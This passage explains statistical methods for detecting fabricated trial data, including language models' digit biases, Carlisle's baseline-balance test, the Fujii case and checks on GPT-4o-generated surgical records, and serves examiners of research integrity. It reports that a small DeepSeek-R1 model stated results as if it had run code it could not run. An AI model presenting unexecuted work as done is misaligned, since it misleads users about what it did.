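Two thirds of the test samples were real, so a classifier that called every sample real would score 67%. One of the five classifiers apparently did this on resampled data. Compared with that baseline, the 85% to 99% from digit frequencies is impressive. It is also puzzling, because the digits in a resampled tumour all come from real measurements.

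The likely explanation is that resampling breaks the correlations between genes. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome usually gain or lose copies together, so a real tumour contains long runs of similar values, which make some digits unusually common in that sample. Resampling mixes values from many tumours and evens out these differences. Consistent with this explanation, digit frequencies varied less among the fake samples than among the real ones. If it is right, the classifiers were detecting the missing correlations between measurements, which digit frequencies happened to summarise compactly.

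The classifiers also needed few measurements. On the imputed data, one stayed above 97.5% accuracy with as few as 30 genes per sample, while the chi-square test would have almost no power with 30 values. But the classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the same kind of fake data and on data from many real tumours, and an examiner with one suspicious spreadsheet has neither. The study did not test whether a classifier trained on one kind of data works on another, and it provides no direct evidence about numbers from a language model.

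### Small digits in models' arithmetic

Language models learn from text full of numbers that follow Benford's law. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, asked whether the models pick up the same bias toward small digits. They first examined Olmo-Mix-1124, a public 22.4-terabyte collection of text used to train open models, and found that its digit frequencies closely matched the law.

A model that writes many 1s may be answering questions whose answers contain many 1s. To rule this out, Shao and colleagues assembled more than 1,000 examples of each of seven kinds of arithmetic problem, including multiplication, simple equations and finding the next number in a sequence. They balanced the correct answers so that the digits 0 to 9 appeared equally often overall. A model without a digit preference should then produce each digit about 10% of the time.

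They tested six open models, all from before 2025, and report that every one wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B, a small French model from 2023, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits in the answers, while 8 and 9 were well below their share. (This is a share of all digits, so the figure to compare it with is 10%, not Benford's 30%.)

The preference for small digits was stronger in wrong answers. For each incorrect answer from Mistral-7B, Shao and colleagues found the first digit that differed from the correct one. These wrong digits followed Benford's law closely. They suggest that a model falls back on its preference for small digits when it is unsure. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, because some of these errors must fall on the leading digit of the answer, and wrong answers of very different sizes would tend to start with 1 anyway.

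The study then looked inside the models for the source of the preference. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and the preference for small digits appeared mainly in the last few. Individual units (neurons) in these layers push the output towards particular digits. The total strength of these pushes across the whole model had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training text.

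On four of the seven tasks, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. In Mistral-7B's answers to questions about roots, the share of 1s fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. The intervention corrected the answers to between 0.2% and 5% of all the problems, depending on the model and task, but overall accuracy changed by only −1.4 to +1.3 percentage points. On equations, it corrected 5.1% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, but accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, so it must have made about 4.4% of answers wrong that had been right. The experiment is good evidence that these neurons produce surplus 1s, but weaker evidence that surplus 1s cause many of the errors. Shao and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the training text created the preference for 1, because proving that would require training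 models on different text.

A preference for small leading digits would help invented numbers satisfy Benford's law, though the study did not test this. A model asked for river lengths or hospital bills might therefore pass where a person who spreads the digits evenly would fail. The same preference would skew the last digits, which should be equally common. If both effects hold, the terminal-digit test is the better choice for numbers a model writes directly, and a pass on Benford's law is weaker evidence of genuine data than it would be for a human suspect.

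These results may not carry over to invented patient data, because the models in the study were trying to solve arithmetic problems correctly. All of them were also small by current standards, with seven to nine billion parameters in the main experiments. Even if the same bias appeared in invented data, it would be hard to detect. If 1 is the last digit 12% of the time and the other digits are equally common, the chi-square test needs about 3,500 values to detect the difference with 80% power. A trial with 40 patients and ten suitable columns has 400 values, and the test would detect the bias about one time in nine. An examiner who decided in advance to count only the 1s would still need about 1,500 values.

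Tests can also be too sensitive when samples are large. Eckhartt and Ruxton cite simulations in which, above roughly 3,000 values, tests of Benford's law increasingly rejected data that departed from it very slightly. Genuine last digits are rarely perfectly even either, because of rounding and instruments. If a dataset is large enough to reveal a two-point preference for certain digits in a language model's numbers, a test could also flag genuine readings from a nurse with an equally small preference.

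### Favourite numbers

Models show quite different digit preferences when asked for a random number. Coronado-Blázquez made 75,600 requests to six models from 2024 and early 2025, in seven languages and at six temperatures. The most common answers were 3 and 4 when the range was 1 to 5; 5 and 7 when it was 1 to 10; and 37, 47 and 73 when it was 1 to 100. GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 answered 7 about 80% of the time when choosing from 1 to 10. For 1 to 5, the most random-looking set of 100 answers had a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, while sets of the same size from an ordinary Python random-number generator had an average p-value of 0.47.

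If the models simply repeated the most common digits in their training text, they should have chosen 1 most often. They almost never chose it, although Gemini 2.0 did favour it when the request was in Japanese. The rarity of 1 fits Coronado-Blázquez's explanation that the models copy people's habits when choosing at random. The low digits in *Benford's Curse* do not conflict with the 7s here, because the digits a model produces depend on what it has been asked to write. Neither task is the same as filling in a table of patients.

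In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Samar Ansari measured the habit more exactly by calculating the probability of every possible answer from the models' outputs instead of counting samples. The numbers in the title are the most common first choices of the instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) for ranges ending at 5, 10, 20, 30 and 100. Agreement was strong only for the two shortest ranges. From 1 to 100, 42 was the top choice in 13 of 33 tests, and 73 was the top choice in six.

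The tuned models were more consistent in which numbers they avoided than in which they chose. When choosing from 1 to 100, they gave numbers such as 20 and 70 almost none of the probability that an even spread would, and numbers such as 35 and 85 about a sixth of it. They almost never chose the first or last number in the range. Models without this tuning also avoided the two ends, though less strongly, and treated round numbers much like any others. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

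A model's favourite numbers change easily with the wording of the prompt. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 30, Qwen3-8B gave 17 a probability of at least 0.95 in Ansari's tests. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) used a different prompt, followed by an opening phrase of the model's own, and found a probability of 0.53 for 15 and 0.47 for 17. The smaller Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.79. In a related test with a range of 1 to 40, Huang and Liu switched off a single neuron in Qwen3-4B, and the share of answers equal to 17 rose from 2% to 77%. An examiner therefore can't expect one list of suspicious numbers to fit the next model, or even the next prompt.

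People increasingly use language models to grade texts, and a model that favours the number 7 may give too many 7s. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measures this preference by asking the model for random whole numbers within the range of scores, using many differently worded prompts. One version places the grading instructions before the request, because the researchers expect the preference to vary with the task. The same caution applies to invented data, so anyone who wants to know which digits a model favours in blood pressures has to ask it for blood pressures.

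### Digits in a table of patients

If the avoidance of round numbers carried over to patient data, it would help distinguish a model's directly written numbers from human records. Records from a busy clinic tend to have too many final 0s and 5s, whereas the model's numbers might have too few. If all ten last digits are equally likely, the chance that 50 values contain no final 0 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200. If 0 never appears and the other nine digits are equally common, it takes about 140 values for the general chi-square test to reach 80% power, far fewer than it takes to detect the lean towards 1. The examiner would first have to check that software had not dropped trailing zeros after the decimal point.

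The prediction could also fail, or even reverse. Medical text is full of blood pressures such as 120/80 and 140/90, so a model that imitates it might write too many round readings. The experiments with dice and coins found that models match a requested distribution better when they write a whole list than when they give a single number, so the strongest digit biases may weaken over a column of 200 values. Some evidence comes from datasets that models produced, including the keratoconus ages and the last-digit patterns in a 2025 ophthalmology study, but a few datasets are not enough to predict which digits a given model will overuse.

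None of these habits matter for code-generated numbers, because a random-number routine doesn't favour particular digits. Benford's law may occasionally be more useful here, because it depends on the shape of the whole distribution, which the model still has to choose. If a script draws viral loads from a bell curve with a mean of 50,000 and a standard deviation of 15,000, about half the values will start with 4 or 5 and only 2% with 1. But real viral loads can range from below a hundred to several million, so a bell curve this narrow would look wrong on a simple graph, even without a digit test.

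An examiner can't always tell from a chat log whether a language model wrote a dataset's numbers directly or generated them with code. Coronado-Blázquez read the written reasoning of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that could not run code. In more than 60% of cases, the model proposed using Python's random-number routine, and in many of those it then stated a result as if it had run the program. Anyone who read only that passage would mistake a directly written number for a code-generated one.

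## Testing whether trial groups are too alike at the start

A baseline-balance test needs only a table that nearly every randomised trial publishes, whereas digit tests usually need individual participant data, which most authors do not share. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of age, weight, blood pressure and similar variables in each group before treatment, to show that the groups were comparable. Someone who invents a trial has to invent this table too, and may not realise that groups can look more alike than random assignment would plausibly make them.

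### How much two random groups should differ

In a randomised trial, chance alone decides which patients join which group, so chance alone explains any difference between the groups before treatment. The likely size of that difference is easy to calculate. Suppose that a trial has two groups of 50 people and that age has a standard deviation of 10 years. The standard error of the difference between the mean ages, which measures how much it varies by chance, is:

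10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2 years

In half of such trials, the mean ages differ by more than 1.35 years. The difference is more than 3.9 years in 5% of trials and less than 0.13 years in another 5%. A nearly perfect match is therefore as unusual as a difference of about four years, although only the large difference looks odd in a table.

The p-value is the share of chance differences at least as large as the observed one, so an age gap of 3.9 years has a p-value of 0.05 and a gap of 0.13 years has one of 0.95. In properly randomised trials, 5% of the p-values for age therefore fall below 0.05, 5% fall above 0.95, and 5% fall in any other interval of the same width. Statisticians call this a uniform distribution. Too many p-values near 0 mean that the groups differ too much, perhaps because someone steered sicker patients into one of them, while too many near 1 mean that the groups are too alike.

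Nick Brown (2017), in *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs*, argues that too little difference between the groups is a better sign of fabrication than too much. A fabricator wants the randomisation to look successful, and an obvious imbalance might attract the reviewers' attention. Brown also points out that people who make up means and standard deviations are making up p-values too, probably without knowing it.

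One close match is weak evidence of fabrication. In the example, the mean ages will be within 0.1 year of each other in about 4% of trials, and a table with ten independent variables has a one-in-three chance of containing at least one match that close. But the probability that five independent variables all match that closely is 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million.

### Carlisle's method

The British anaesthetist John Carlisle turned this reasoning into a routine that gives one number for each trial. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, describe the steps. Here they are for a trial with five variables, each matching as closely as mean ages of 59.6 and 59.7 in the two groups of 50:

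1. Calculate a p-value for each variable from the printed means, standard deviations and group sizes. A difference of 0.1 year is 0.05 standard errors, and its p-value is 0.96.
2. Subtract the p-value from 1, which leaves 0.04.
3. Convert the result to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. For 0.04, it is −1.75.
4. Add up the z-scores and divide by the square root of the number of variables. This is Stouffer's method, and here it gives −3.92.
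5. Convert the total back to a probability, which is about 0.00004.

A combined value near 0 means the groups are too alike, and a value near 1 means they are too different. In the first step, Carlisle calculates the p-value in two or three ways, including a simulation of 100,000 random trials, and keeps the result closest to 0.5.

The combined value in the example is about 1 in 22,000, much higher than the 1 in 10 million probability that all five variables match within a limit chosen in advance. It is higher because Stouffer's method counts every trial whose z-scores have a total this low, including trials with two or three near-perfect matches and some ordinary differences. An examiner who notices the close matches only after reading the table should rely on the combined value.

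The method can also detect groups that are too alike overall when no single variable matches startlingly well. Brown lists ten p-values between 0.43 and 0.95, nine of them above 0.7, that combine to 0.002. But if five variables are far too alike and five are far too different, their z-scores can add up to zero, and the trial looks normal.

### The Fujii case

The best-known use of the method was against Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist who studied nausea after surgery. The first warning came much earlier, in 2000, when Kranke and colleagues wrote to a journal about 47 of his articles (Miller, 2012, *Retraction of articles written by Dr. Yoshitaka Fujii*). In 13 of them, the headache rate was identical in every group, and in eight more the groups differed by no more than one patient. Miller, whose own journal had published some of the articles, regrets that the journals did not follow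 this up.

Toho University dismissed Fujii in February 2012, after an inquiry into studies he had conducted without ethical approval. Carlisle's analysis of 168 of his trials, published the next month, found that 28 of 33 variables had distributions inconsistent with chance, with probabilities ranging from 1 in 25 to less than 1 in 10³³. Journal editors then asked the universities where Fujii had worked for evidence that the data were real, and the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists examined 212 of his papers, checked laboratory notebooks and interviewed his co-authors. *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers* (Dyer, 2012) reported that the society concluded he had faked 172 papers. The statistical evidence was strong, but investigators could also point to missing records.

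Carlisle, Dexter and colleagues (2015), in *Calculating the probability of random sampling for continuous variables*, reported that simulations had exposed a fault in the 2012 calculation, which had made some of the p-values too small. They reanalysed 158 of the Fujii trials by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random samples and counts how often they give results like the published ones. The number of trials with a p-value below 0.001 fell from 56 to 30. Chance alone would produce fewer than one, so the results still strongly supported the conclusion about Fujii.

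The same analysis shows how much the case depended on the number of trials. In 56 of the 158 trials, the simulation gave a p-value of 0.05 or higher. An examiner with only one of those papers would have seen nothing wrong with its baseline table.

### Five thousand trials

*Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (Carlisle, 2017) then applied the method to 72,261 means of 29,789 variables in 5,087 trials from six anaesthetic journals and two general medical ones. Among the unretracted trials, 15.2% had a combined value within 0.05 of 0 or 1, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Among the 72 retracted trials, 43% did.

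At a much stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000, the method flagged eight of the retracted trials and 82 of the 5,015 others. Seven of the eight were Fujii's, so the method caught only one retracted trial by anyone else. Some of the other retractions may have had nothing to do with invented data, since journals also retract trials that lack ethical approval. Chance would account for at most about one of the 82 flags, so there was something wrong with most of those tables or with the test's assumptions. Carlisle's list of possible causes includes fraud, honest error, correlated variables, stratified allocation and poor methodology.

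Brown looked up three of the flagged trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found a likely innocent explanation for each:

- A trial in children with hepatitis B had three liver scores, and its groups looked too different, with a probability of 0.00002. One score was simply the sum of the other two. Leaving it out changed the probability to 0.001. Carlisle had noted the correlation in his spreadsheet but had not adjusted for it.
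- A trial of epilepsy drugs reported mean IQs of 99.1, 92.0 and 100.0 in its three groups and a p-value of 0.07. The printed means imply a p-value of about 0.000007. If the middle figure was a slip for 103.0, or perhaps 96.0, the reported p-value is about right.
- A trial in psoriasis labelled its measures of spread as standard errors, and Carlisle converted them to standard deviations. That made the standard deviation of the patients' ages about 80 years, so the groups looked too alike, with a combined value of 0.006. The numbers were almost certainly standard deviations already, and with that correction the value is 0.79.

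Three trials are a small sample, and Brown chose ones with few variables, where a single error has the most influence. Still, such errors can produce extreme results. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, so confusing the two in a group of 49 people changes the apparent spread by a factor of seven.

Klang and Olsson applied Carlisle's method to 568 trials to estimate how common this is. The trials came from all areas of medicine and were taken consecutively from PubMed in February 2022. The combined p-value was within 0.05 of 0 or 1 in 26.2% of them. The groups were too alike in 45 trials and too different in 104, while chance would produce about 28 of each. Swapping standard errors and standard deviations removed the extreme result in 9 of the 45 and 23 of the 104, but that doesn't prove the trial authors had mixed them up.

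Klang and Olsson conclude that the excess indicates problems with randomisation. That seems too strong for the trials whose groups were too alike. When they assumed a correlation of 0.2 between all the variables in a trial, the share with groups too alike fell from 7.9% to 6.0%, and at 0.4 it fell to 3.3%, below the 5% expected by chance. The excess was also concentrated in trials with more than seven variables, as one would expect if correlation was causing it. The excess of trials with groups too different is harder to explain by correlation, because even at a correlation of 0.8, 8.1% of trials fell into this category.

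### Rounding and other complications

Papers usually report rounded means, which can make groups look identical. If the trial with two groups of 50 reports mean ages in whole years, the two figures will match about one time in five. When they match, a t-test on the rounded means gives a p-value of exactly 1, which Stouffer's method cannot use because the z-score is infinite. Carlisle, Dexter and colleagues found that their formula-based methods became inaccurate when papers reported means imprecisely. Simulating the trial and rounding the simulated means in the same way as the paper avoids most of the problem.

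*Rounding, but not randomisation method, non-normality, or correlation, affected baseline p-value distributions*, a simulation study by Bolland, Gamble and colleagues (2019), probably does not contradict the worry about correlation, despite its title. Correlation leaves the p-value for each variable uniform, so it does no harm when an examiner pools p-values from a great many trials. The problem arises when someone combines the p-values within a single trial as if they were independent.

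Skewed data can also distort the calculation, because a t-test assumes that means follow a bell curve. In small groups, the means of a variable such as length of hospital stay may not, though Klang and Olsson cite simulations in which this made little difference. Stratified randomisation may also cause close matches. If the organisers randomise older and younger patients separately to keep the groups balanced, the mean ages will be closer than chance alone would make them. Klang and Olsson found no significant difference between stratified and other trials, perhaps because stratification usually involves only one or two of the variables in the table.

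Yes-or-no variables such as sex need separate treatment because the p-value for a count can take only certain values, so it cannot be uniformly distributed. For example, two groups of 50 drawn from a population that is half female will have exactly the same number of women about 8% of the time. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) reports that some researchers have applied the method to such variables without adjustment and obtained p-values that were wrong by orders of magnitude.

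Several of these problems can be avoided by not assuming that baseline p-values follow a uniform distribution. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* instead compares the whole distribution of baseline p-values in suspect trials with that from a large number of authentic trials, which already reflects the usual rounding and correlations. Faults at opposite ends of the distribution therefore need not cancel out, as they can in Stouffer's method.

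### When the correlations are unknown

If two groups happen to match closely on weight, they are more likely to match on blood pressure too, because weight and blood pressure are correlated. A method that treats the matches as independent overstates how unlikely they are to occur together, and the printed table seldom gives the correlations needed to correct for this.

Proschan and Shaw worked out how much it matters. Their test converts the difference on each variable to a z-score, with 0 for a perfect match, and adds up the squares:

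L² = Z₁² + Z₂² + … + Z_k²

Here k is the number of variables. A small L² means that the groups are too alike. (The test ignores groups that are too different.) If the variables are independent, L² follows a standard chi-squared distribution and the examiner can look up its probability. If they are correlated, L² behaves like this sum instead:

L² = λ₁X₁ + λ₂X₂ + … + λ_kX_k

Each X is the square of an independent draw from a standard bell curve. The weights λ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which describe how the variation is shared among independent directions. They add up to k, so the average of L² is k whatever the correlations are, but its variance is twice the sum of the squared weights. With ten variables, the variance is 20 if they are all independent (every weight is 1) and 200 if they are perfectly correlated (one weight is 10 and the rest are 0). A wider spread makes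 very small values of L² more common in trials with genuine data.

Proschan and Shaw calculated how often an examiner who assumes independence would suspect an honest trial, using a threshold meant to give 5%:

| Correlation between every pair of variables | 5 variables | 10 variables | 25 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.25 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 11.2% |
| 0.50 | 9.0% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
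| 0.75 | 18.2% | 33.8% | 49.6% |

If the examiner sets the threshold for the worst case, perfect correlation, the test almost never flags anything. With 25 variables and a true correlation of 0.75, it would flag an honest trial about 8 times in 10²⁰. As a compromise, Proschan and Shaw recommend assuming a correlation of 0.75 between every pair of variables. This is almost certainly higher than in any real trial, so if L² is still improbably small, the examiner has good reason to ask for the raw data and repeat the test using the actual correlations.

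Proschan and Shaw try their test on one of Fujii's retracted studies, in which 24 dogs each received one of three doses of a sedative. For two of the dose groups, the eight baseline variables give an L² of 0.2556. The probability of a value this small is about 0.00001 if the variables are independent and 0.14 if they are perfectly correlated. If every correlation is 0.9, which Proschan and Shaw consider unrealistically high, the probability is 0.0055. They judge that low enough to justify an investigation.

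Rounding weakens even this result somewhat. Four of the eight variables have the same printed mean in both groups, and three of those are blood pressures reported in whole numbers, such as 5 and 5. The test counts all four as perfect matches. With groups of eight dogs and a standard deviation of 2, means rounded to whole numbers will match by chance more than a third of the time. A rough calculation that allows for rounding raises the probability under independence from 1 in 100,000 to around 1 in 10,000, and the figure of 0.0055 would presumably rise as well.

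Some tables, however, match too closely for correlation to be a plausible explanation. In the example of five variables that all match within 0.05 standard errors, the probability rises from one in ten million to only about one in 200,000 if every correlation is 0.9. Unknown correlations matter most when the evidence is only moderate, as it is for most flagged trials. Proschan and Shaw therefore say that nobody should conclude fraud from a small L² under the assumption of independence. In another research group's trials, which Bolland and colleagues had examined, the warning signs also included suspiciously fast recruitment and very few deaths or dropouts among older, sicker patients.

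### Trials made by a language model

None of the works discussed here applies a baseline-balance test to a trial invented by a language model, so what follows is prediction.

If a program draws the baseline values for both groups of invented patients from the same distribution, the groups differ only by chance, as they would in a real randomised trial. The p-values are therefore uniform, and the test flags such trials only at its false-positive rate.

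Stouffer's method and the basic version of L² may even flag real trials more often than invented ones, so an editor comparing the two could easily suspect the real one. Both methods assume that a trial's variables are independent, which is true when a simple script draws each variable separately. With ten variables and a 5% threshold, the basic version of L² would flag about 5% of these scripted trials but 15% of honest trials in which every correlation is 0.5.

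A normal baseline table is therefore no evidence that patients existed. Levayer and colleagues examined 167 trials from spine journals and suggested that readers could generally assume such trials were genuine. But they also said their approach would detect fraud "provided it presents as non-random allocation", and code-generated fraud does not have to present that way. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a response to their work, argues that nobody should infer the presence or absence of fraud from the published figures alone.

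The test can still detect some errors in scripts. A script that resets the random seed to the same value before generating each group will produce identical groups. Adjusting every group to a specified mean will also make them too alike. The groups will be too different if the script adds the treatment effect to a baseline column by mistake.

Baseline tables that a model writes directly are more promising. To get the differences right, the model would have to scale them to the standard error, which depends on the size of the groups. A model that has simply learned what a balanced table looks like might write 59.6 beside 60.0 whether the trial had 40 patients or 4,000. Suppose that it writes ten unrelated variables, each with a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which for age is 0.4 years. Carlisle's method would give:

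| People in each group | p-value for each variable | Combined value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.00003 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.0008 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 2,000 | 0.21 | 0.995 |

The same habit makes the groups far too alike in a small trial, unremarkable with 500 people in each group, and too different with 2,000. Most trials are small. The median trial in Klang and Olsson's sample had 102 participants in total, so the row for groups of 50 is the most typical. At that size, the result would also hold under Proschan and Shaw's precaution, since L² with every correlation set to 0.75 has a probability of about 0.0003.

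No model will be as regular as this. Published tables usually contain one or two noticeable imbalances, and a model that imitates them might add some too. Under Stouffer's method, a few of these would offset the close matches and change the result. A model might also calculate suitable differences if the prompt gives the group sizes, or write and run a script with no mention of it in the output.

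A model can also write the individual patients directly and calculate the group means from them. If the first ten of the twenty ages composed for the first section were the treatment group and the last ten the control group, their means would be 59.0 and 60.2, with a p-value of about 0.75. One such value is unremarkable, but each rising run in the list covers most of the age range, so any block of ten contains a similar mixture of younger and older patients, much as it would after stratified randomisation. If a model wrote every column this way, the groups would tend to match too closely on all of them, and the test could flag the trial. An examiner who had the rows could see the runs directly.

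## Checking the shape of each variable and the links between variables

A baseline table shows only averages and spreads. With the individual participant data, an examiner can plot every patient's value to see the shape of each variable's distribution, and can check whether the values in each row are plausible together. These checks look like the most promising ones for code-generated numbers, because somebody still has to specify each variable's distribution in the random-number routine and which variables rise and fall together.

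### What the rows add

Most medical measurements have a typical shape. The heights of adult women form roughly a bell curve. Length of hospital stay has a long tail, because most patients go home within days and a few stay for months. A histogram, which shows how many patients fall into each band of values, is often enough to reveal an implausible shape.

Real data also contain errors and gaps. Nurses misread scales, patients miss visits, and someone types a weight of 710 kg instead of 71.0 kg. A file with no gaps or odd values is therefore suspicious, but only slightly, because careful researchers clean their data before sharing them.

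The links between variables are harder to invent. Some are exact, such as body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so an examiner can recalculate it for every patient. Others are tendencies, which the correlation coefficient r measures on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0 there is no straight-line relationship, and at 1 all the points lie on a rising line. Tall people tend to weigh more, but plenty of short people outweigh tall ones, so r for height and weight lies between 0 and 1. A dataset with 13 variables has 78 pairs of variables. Crone and Green note that fabricators may overlook these links or find them hard to imitate.

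### How people get correlations wrong

In an experiment in Iran, 34 medical faculty members saw summary statistics for the height and weight of 65 female students, then made up data for 40 more as if they were committing fraud. The real correlation between height and weight was 0.43, but it was above 0.70 in 18 of the 34 invented datasets and at least 0.90 in ten. The same people also invented birth weights for boys born at 38 weeks or later. The real correlation between birth weight and length of pregnancy was only 0.03, but 13 people produced one above 0.70. Presumably they knew that longer pregnancies produce heavier babies and exaggerated the link.

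Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Outlying Correlation Coefficients in Multicenter Clinical Trials*, used the height and weight datasets to try out tests for trials run at many hospitals. They placed each invented dataset among 19 simulated hospitals with the real correlation of 0.43, and repeated this 100 times. For half of the invented datasets, the tests picked out the fake more than 90% of the time. The tests mostly missed the datasets whose correlation was close to the real one.

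One of the tests first converts each correlation to a scale on which chance variation is nearly the same for weak and strong correlations:

z(r) = ½ × ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

It then compares a hospital with the typical value for the trial:

score = (z(r) − typical z) / √(σ² + 1/(n − 3))

Here n is the number of patients at the hospital, and σ measures how much the true correlation varies between hospitals. A score beyond about ±2 is flagged.

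The p-value depends heavily on σ. In one real trial where nobody suspected fraud, a hospital with 226 patients had a correlation of 0.82 between systolic and diastolic blood pressure, while the trial average was 0.57. With σ at 0.17, the score is about 2.8, and Desmet and colleagues report a p-value of 0.006. If the examiner assumes that every hospital has the same true correlation, σ drops out of the formula and the p-value falls below one in a trillion.

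Small hospitals can also produce extreme correlations for ordinary reasons. At another hospital, staff had apparently rounded blood pressures to the nearest 10, so five patients made only three different points on the graph, which happened to lie on a straight line and gave a perfect correlation.

People who fabricate data do not always make correlations too strong. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* compared genuine data from 21 laboratories with data invented by 28 researchers for the Stroop task. In this psychology experiment, people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. The invented correlations varied more than the genuine ones, but few were higher than the highest genuine one. The study measured each check by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random fabricated dataset as more suspicious than a random genuine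 one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Four checks on correlations had AUCs between 0.55 and 0.83, while digit tests did no better than chance.

Nineteen of the 28 researchers said they had used random-number generators, which makes them the closest human equivalent to a model that writes a script. Using a generator had no consistent effect on detection.

### Surgical records from a description

A few simple checks can reveal a lot about a dataset that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced without being given any statistics. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) wanted openly synthetic data for teaching and research. They described 13 variables to the model in words and asked for 6,166 surgical patients. They compared these with the same number of real patients from VitalDB, a public database of operations at a hospital in Seoul.

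They found no missing values or formatting errors, and every BMI matched the patient's height and weight. They also judged the means and ranges plausible. However, every measured variable except BMI, which is calculated from height and weight, has a mean almost exactly halfway between its lowest and highest values. Ages run from 18 to 89, with a mean of 53.52, and heights from 150 to 199 cm, with a mean of 174.51 cm.

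The spread of the ages is just as telling. The paper does not print standard deviations, but its 95% confidence intervals (ranges that indicate how precisely a mean is known) allow a rough calculation. For age, the interval is 53.00 to 54.04, so half its width is 0.52:

SD = √6,166 × 0.52 / 1.96 = 20.8 years

If every whole age from 18 to 89 is equally likely, there are 72 possible ages and the standard deviation is:

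√[(72² − 1)/12] = 20.8 years

The real patients' ages had a standard deviation of about 14.4 years. Barr and colleagues did not make this calculation, and rounding in the published interval leaves the first result uncertain by about 0.2. Apart from BMI, the other measured variables give the same picture:

| Variable | Middle of range | Mean | SD from the interval | SD if evenly spread | SD in VitalDB |
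|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 53.5 | 53.5 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 14.4 |
| Height (cm) | 174.5 | 174.5 | 14.2 | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Weight (kg) | 97.0 | 97.4 | 30.4 | 30.3 | 11.6 |
| Operation (hours) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Hospital stay (hours) | 156.0 | 154.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 269 |

The variables almost certainly came from a routine that picks any value between two limits with equal probability. On average, such a routine would produce about 86 patients of each age from 18 to 89, and as many patients weighing 140 kg as 70 kg. The file's size, about 80,000 entries, also suggests that GPT-4o ran a script, though the paper does not say so.

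The last row of the table shows that the invented hospital stays lack a long tail. In VitalDB, the mean stay was 167 hours and the standard deviation was about 269. A quantity that cannot be negative and has a standard deviation larger than its mean must have a long tail of high values. None of the invented patients stayed longer than 300 hours.

The categorical variables have the same fault, and this time Barr and colleagues noticed it. Anaesthetists grade patients from 1 (healthy) to 6 (a brain-dead organ donor), and grade 5 is for patients who will probably die without the operation. GPT-4o put between 19% and 21% of patients in each of the first five grades. A chi-square test for equal shares gives 7.1, below the threshold of 9.49, so the differences between grades could be due to chance. GPT-4o invented 1,174 patients in grade 5, while VitalDB had none. Half the invented patients had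 diabetes and half needed a blood transfusion, compared with 10% and 5% of the real patients.

The BMI values show that height and weight were not linked. The highest BMI was 66.2. Nobody in the dataset was shorter than 150 cm or heavier than 149 kg, so this patient must have been almost exactly 150 cm tall and 149 kg. The lowest, 11.4, belongs to someone who weighed about 45 kg and was close to 199 cm tall. GPT-4o had calculated every BMI correctly, but anyone who sorted the file by BMI would see that something was wrong.

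### Surgical records from real statistics

Barr and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the means, standard deviations and ranges of the VitalDB variables, along with the share of patients in each category. For the lengths of the operation and hospital stay, they supplied statistics of the logarithms, which helps to reproduce a long tail. This time 12 of the 13 variables showed no significant difference from the real data. One of the 12 was the case number, which counts from 1 to 6,166.

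The exception was BMI, with a mean of 23.60 compared with 23.32 in VitalDB. It was also the only measured variable whose statistics the prompt left out, because GPT-4o had to calculate it from height and weight. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.023 for the difference, but the printed means and intervals imply about 0.0005.)

The means and spreads of height and weight were nearly right, so the likely explanation is that GPT-4o drew them independently. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, supports this. The average BMI depends on how height and weight are related, approximately as follows:

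mean BMI ≈ (mean weight / mean height²) × (1 + 3a² − 2rab)

Here a is the standard deviation of height divided by its mean, b is the same ratio for weight, and r is their correlation. The term 3a² appears because dividing by the square of height raises the BMI of short people more than it lowers that of tall people. If short people also tend to be lighter, the last term brings the average back down.

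In the generated data, the mean weight was 61.70 kg and the mean height was 1.6241 m, so the first part of the formula is 23.39. The confidence interval for height implies a standard deviation of about 8.4 cm, so a is 0.052. The reported mean BMI was 23.60, and with r at 0 the formula predicts 23.58, or 23.59 if the heights vary as much as the real ones did.

For the VitalDB patients, the first part of the formula is 23.38, a is 0.053 and b is 0.188. With a correlation of 0, the formula would give 23.58 for them too. The reported 23.32 requires r to be about 0.55, a believable correlation between height and weight.

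The standard deviation of BMI also suggests that height and weight were generated independently, and the effect is much easier to see. It was about 3.6 in VitalDB and about 5.2 in the generated data. Independent heights and weights would give roughly 5.0. The generated patients therefore included too many very thin and very heavy people. All of these figures come from rounded means and intervals, but Barr and colleagues published both generated datasets as Excel files, so a graph of height against weight would test the explanation directly. They acknowledge that they did not assess whether the generated data preserved relationships between variables.

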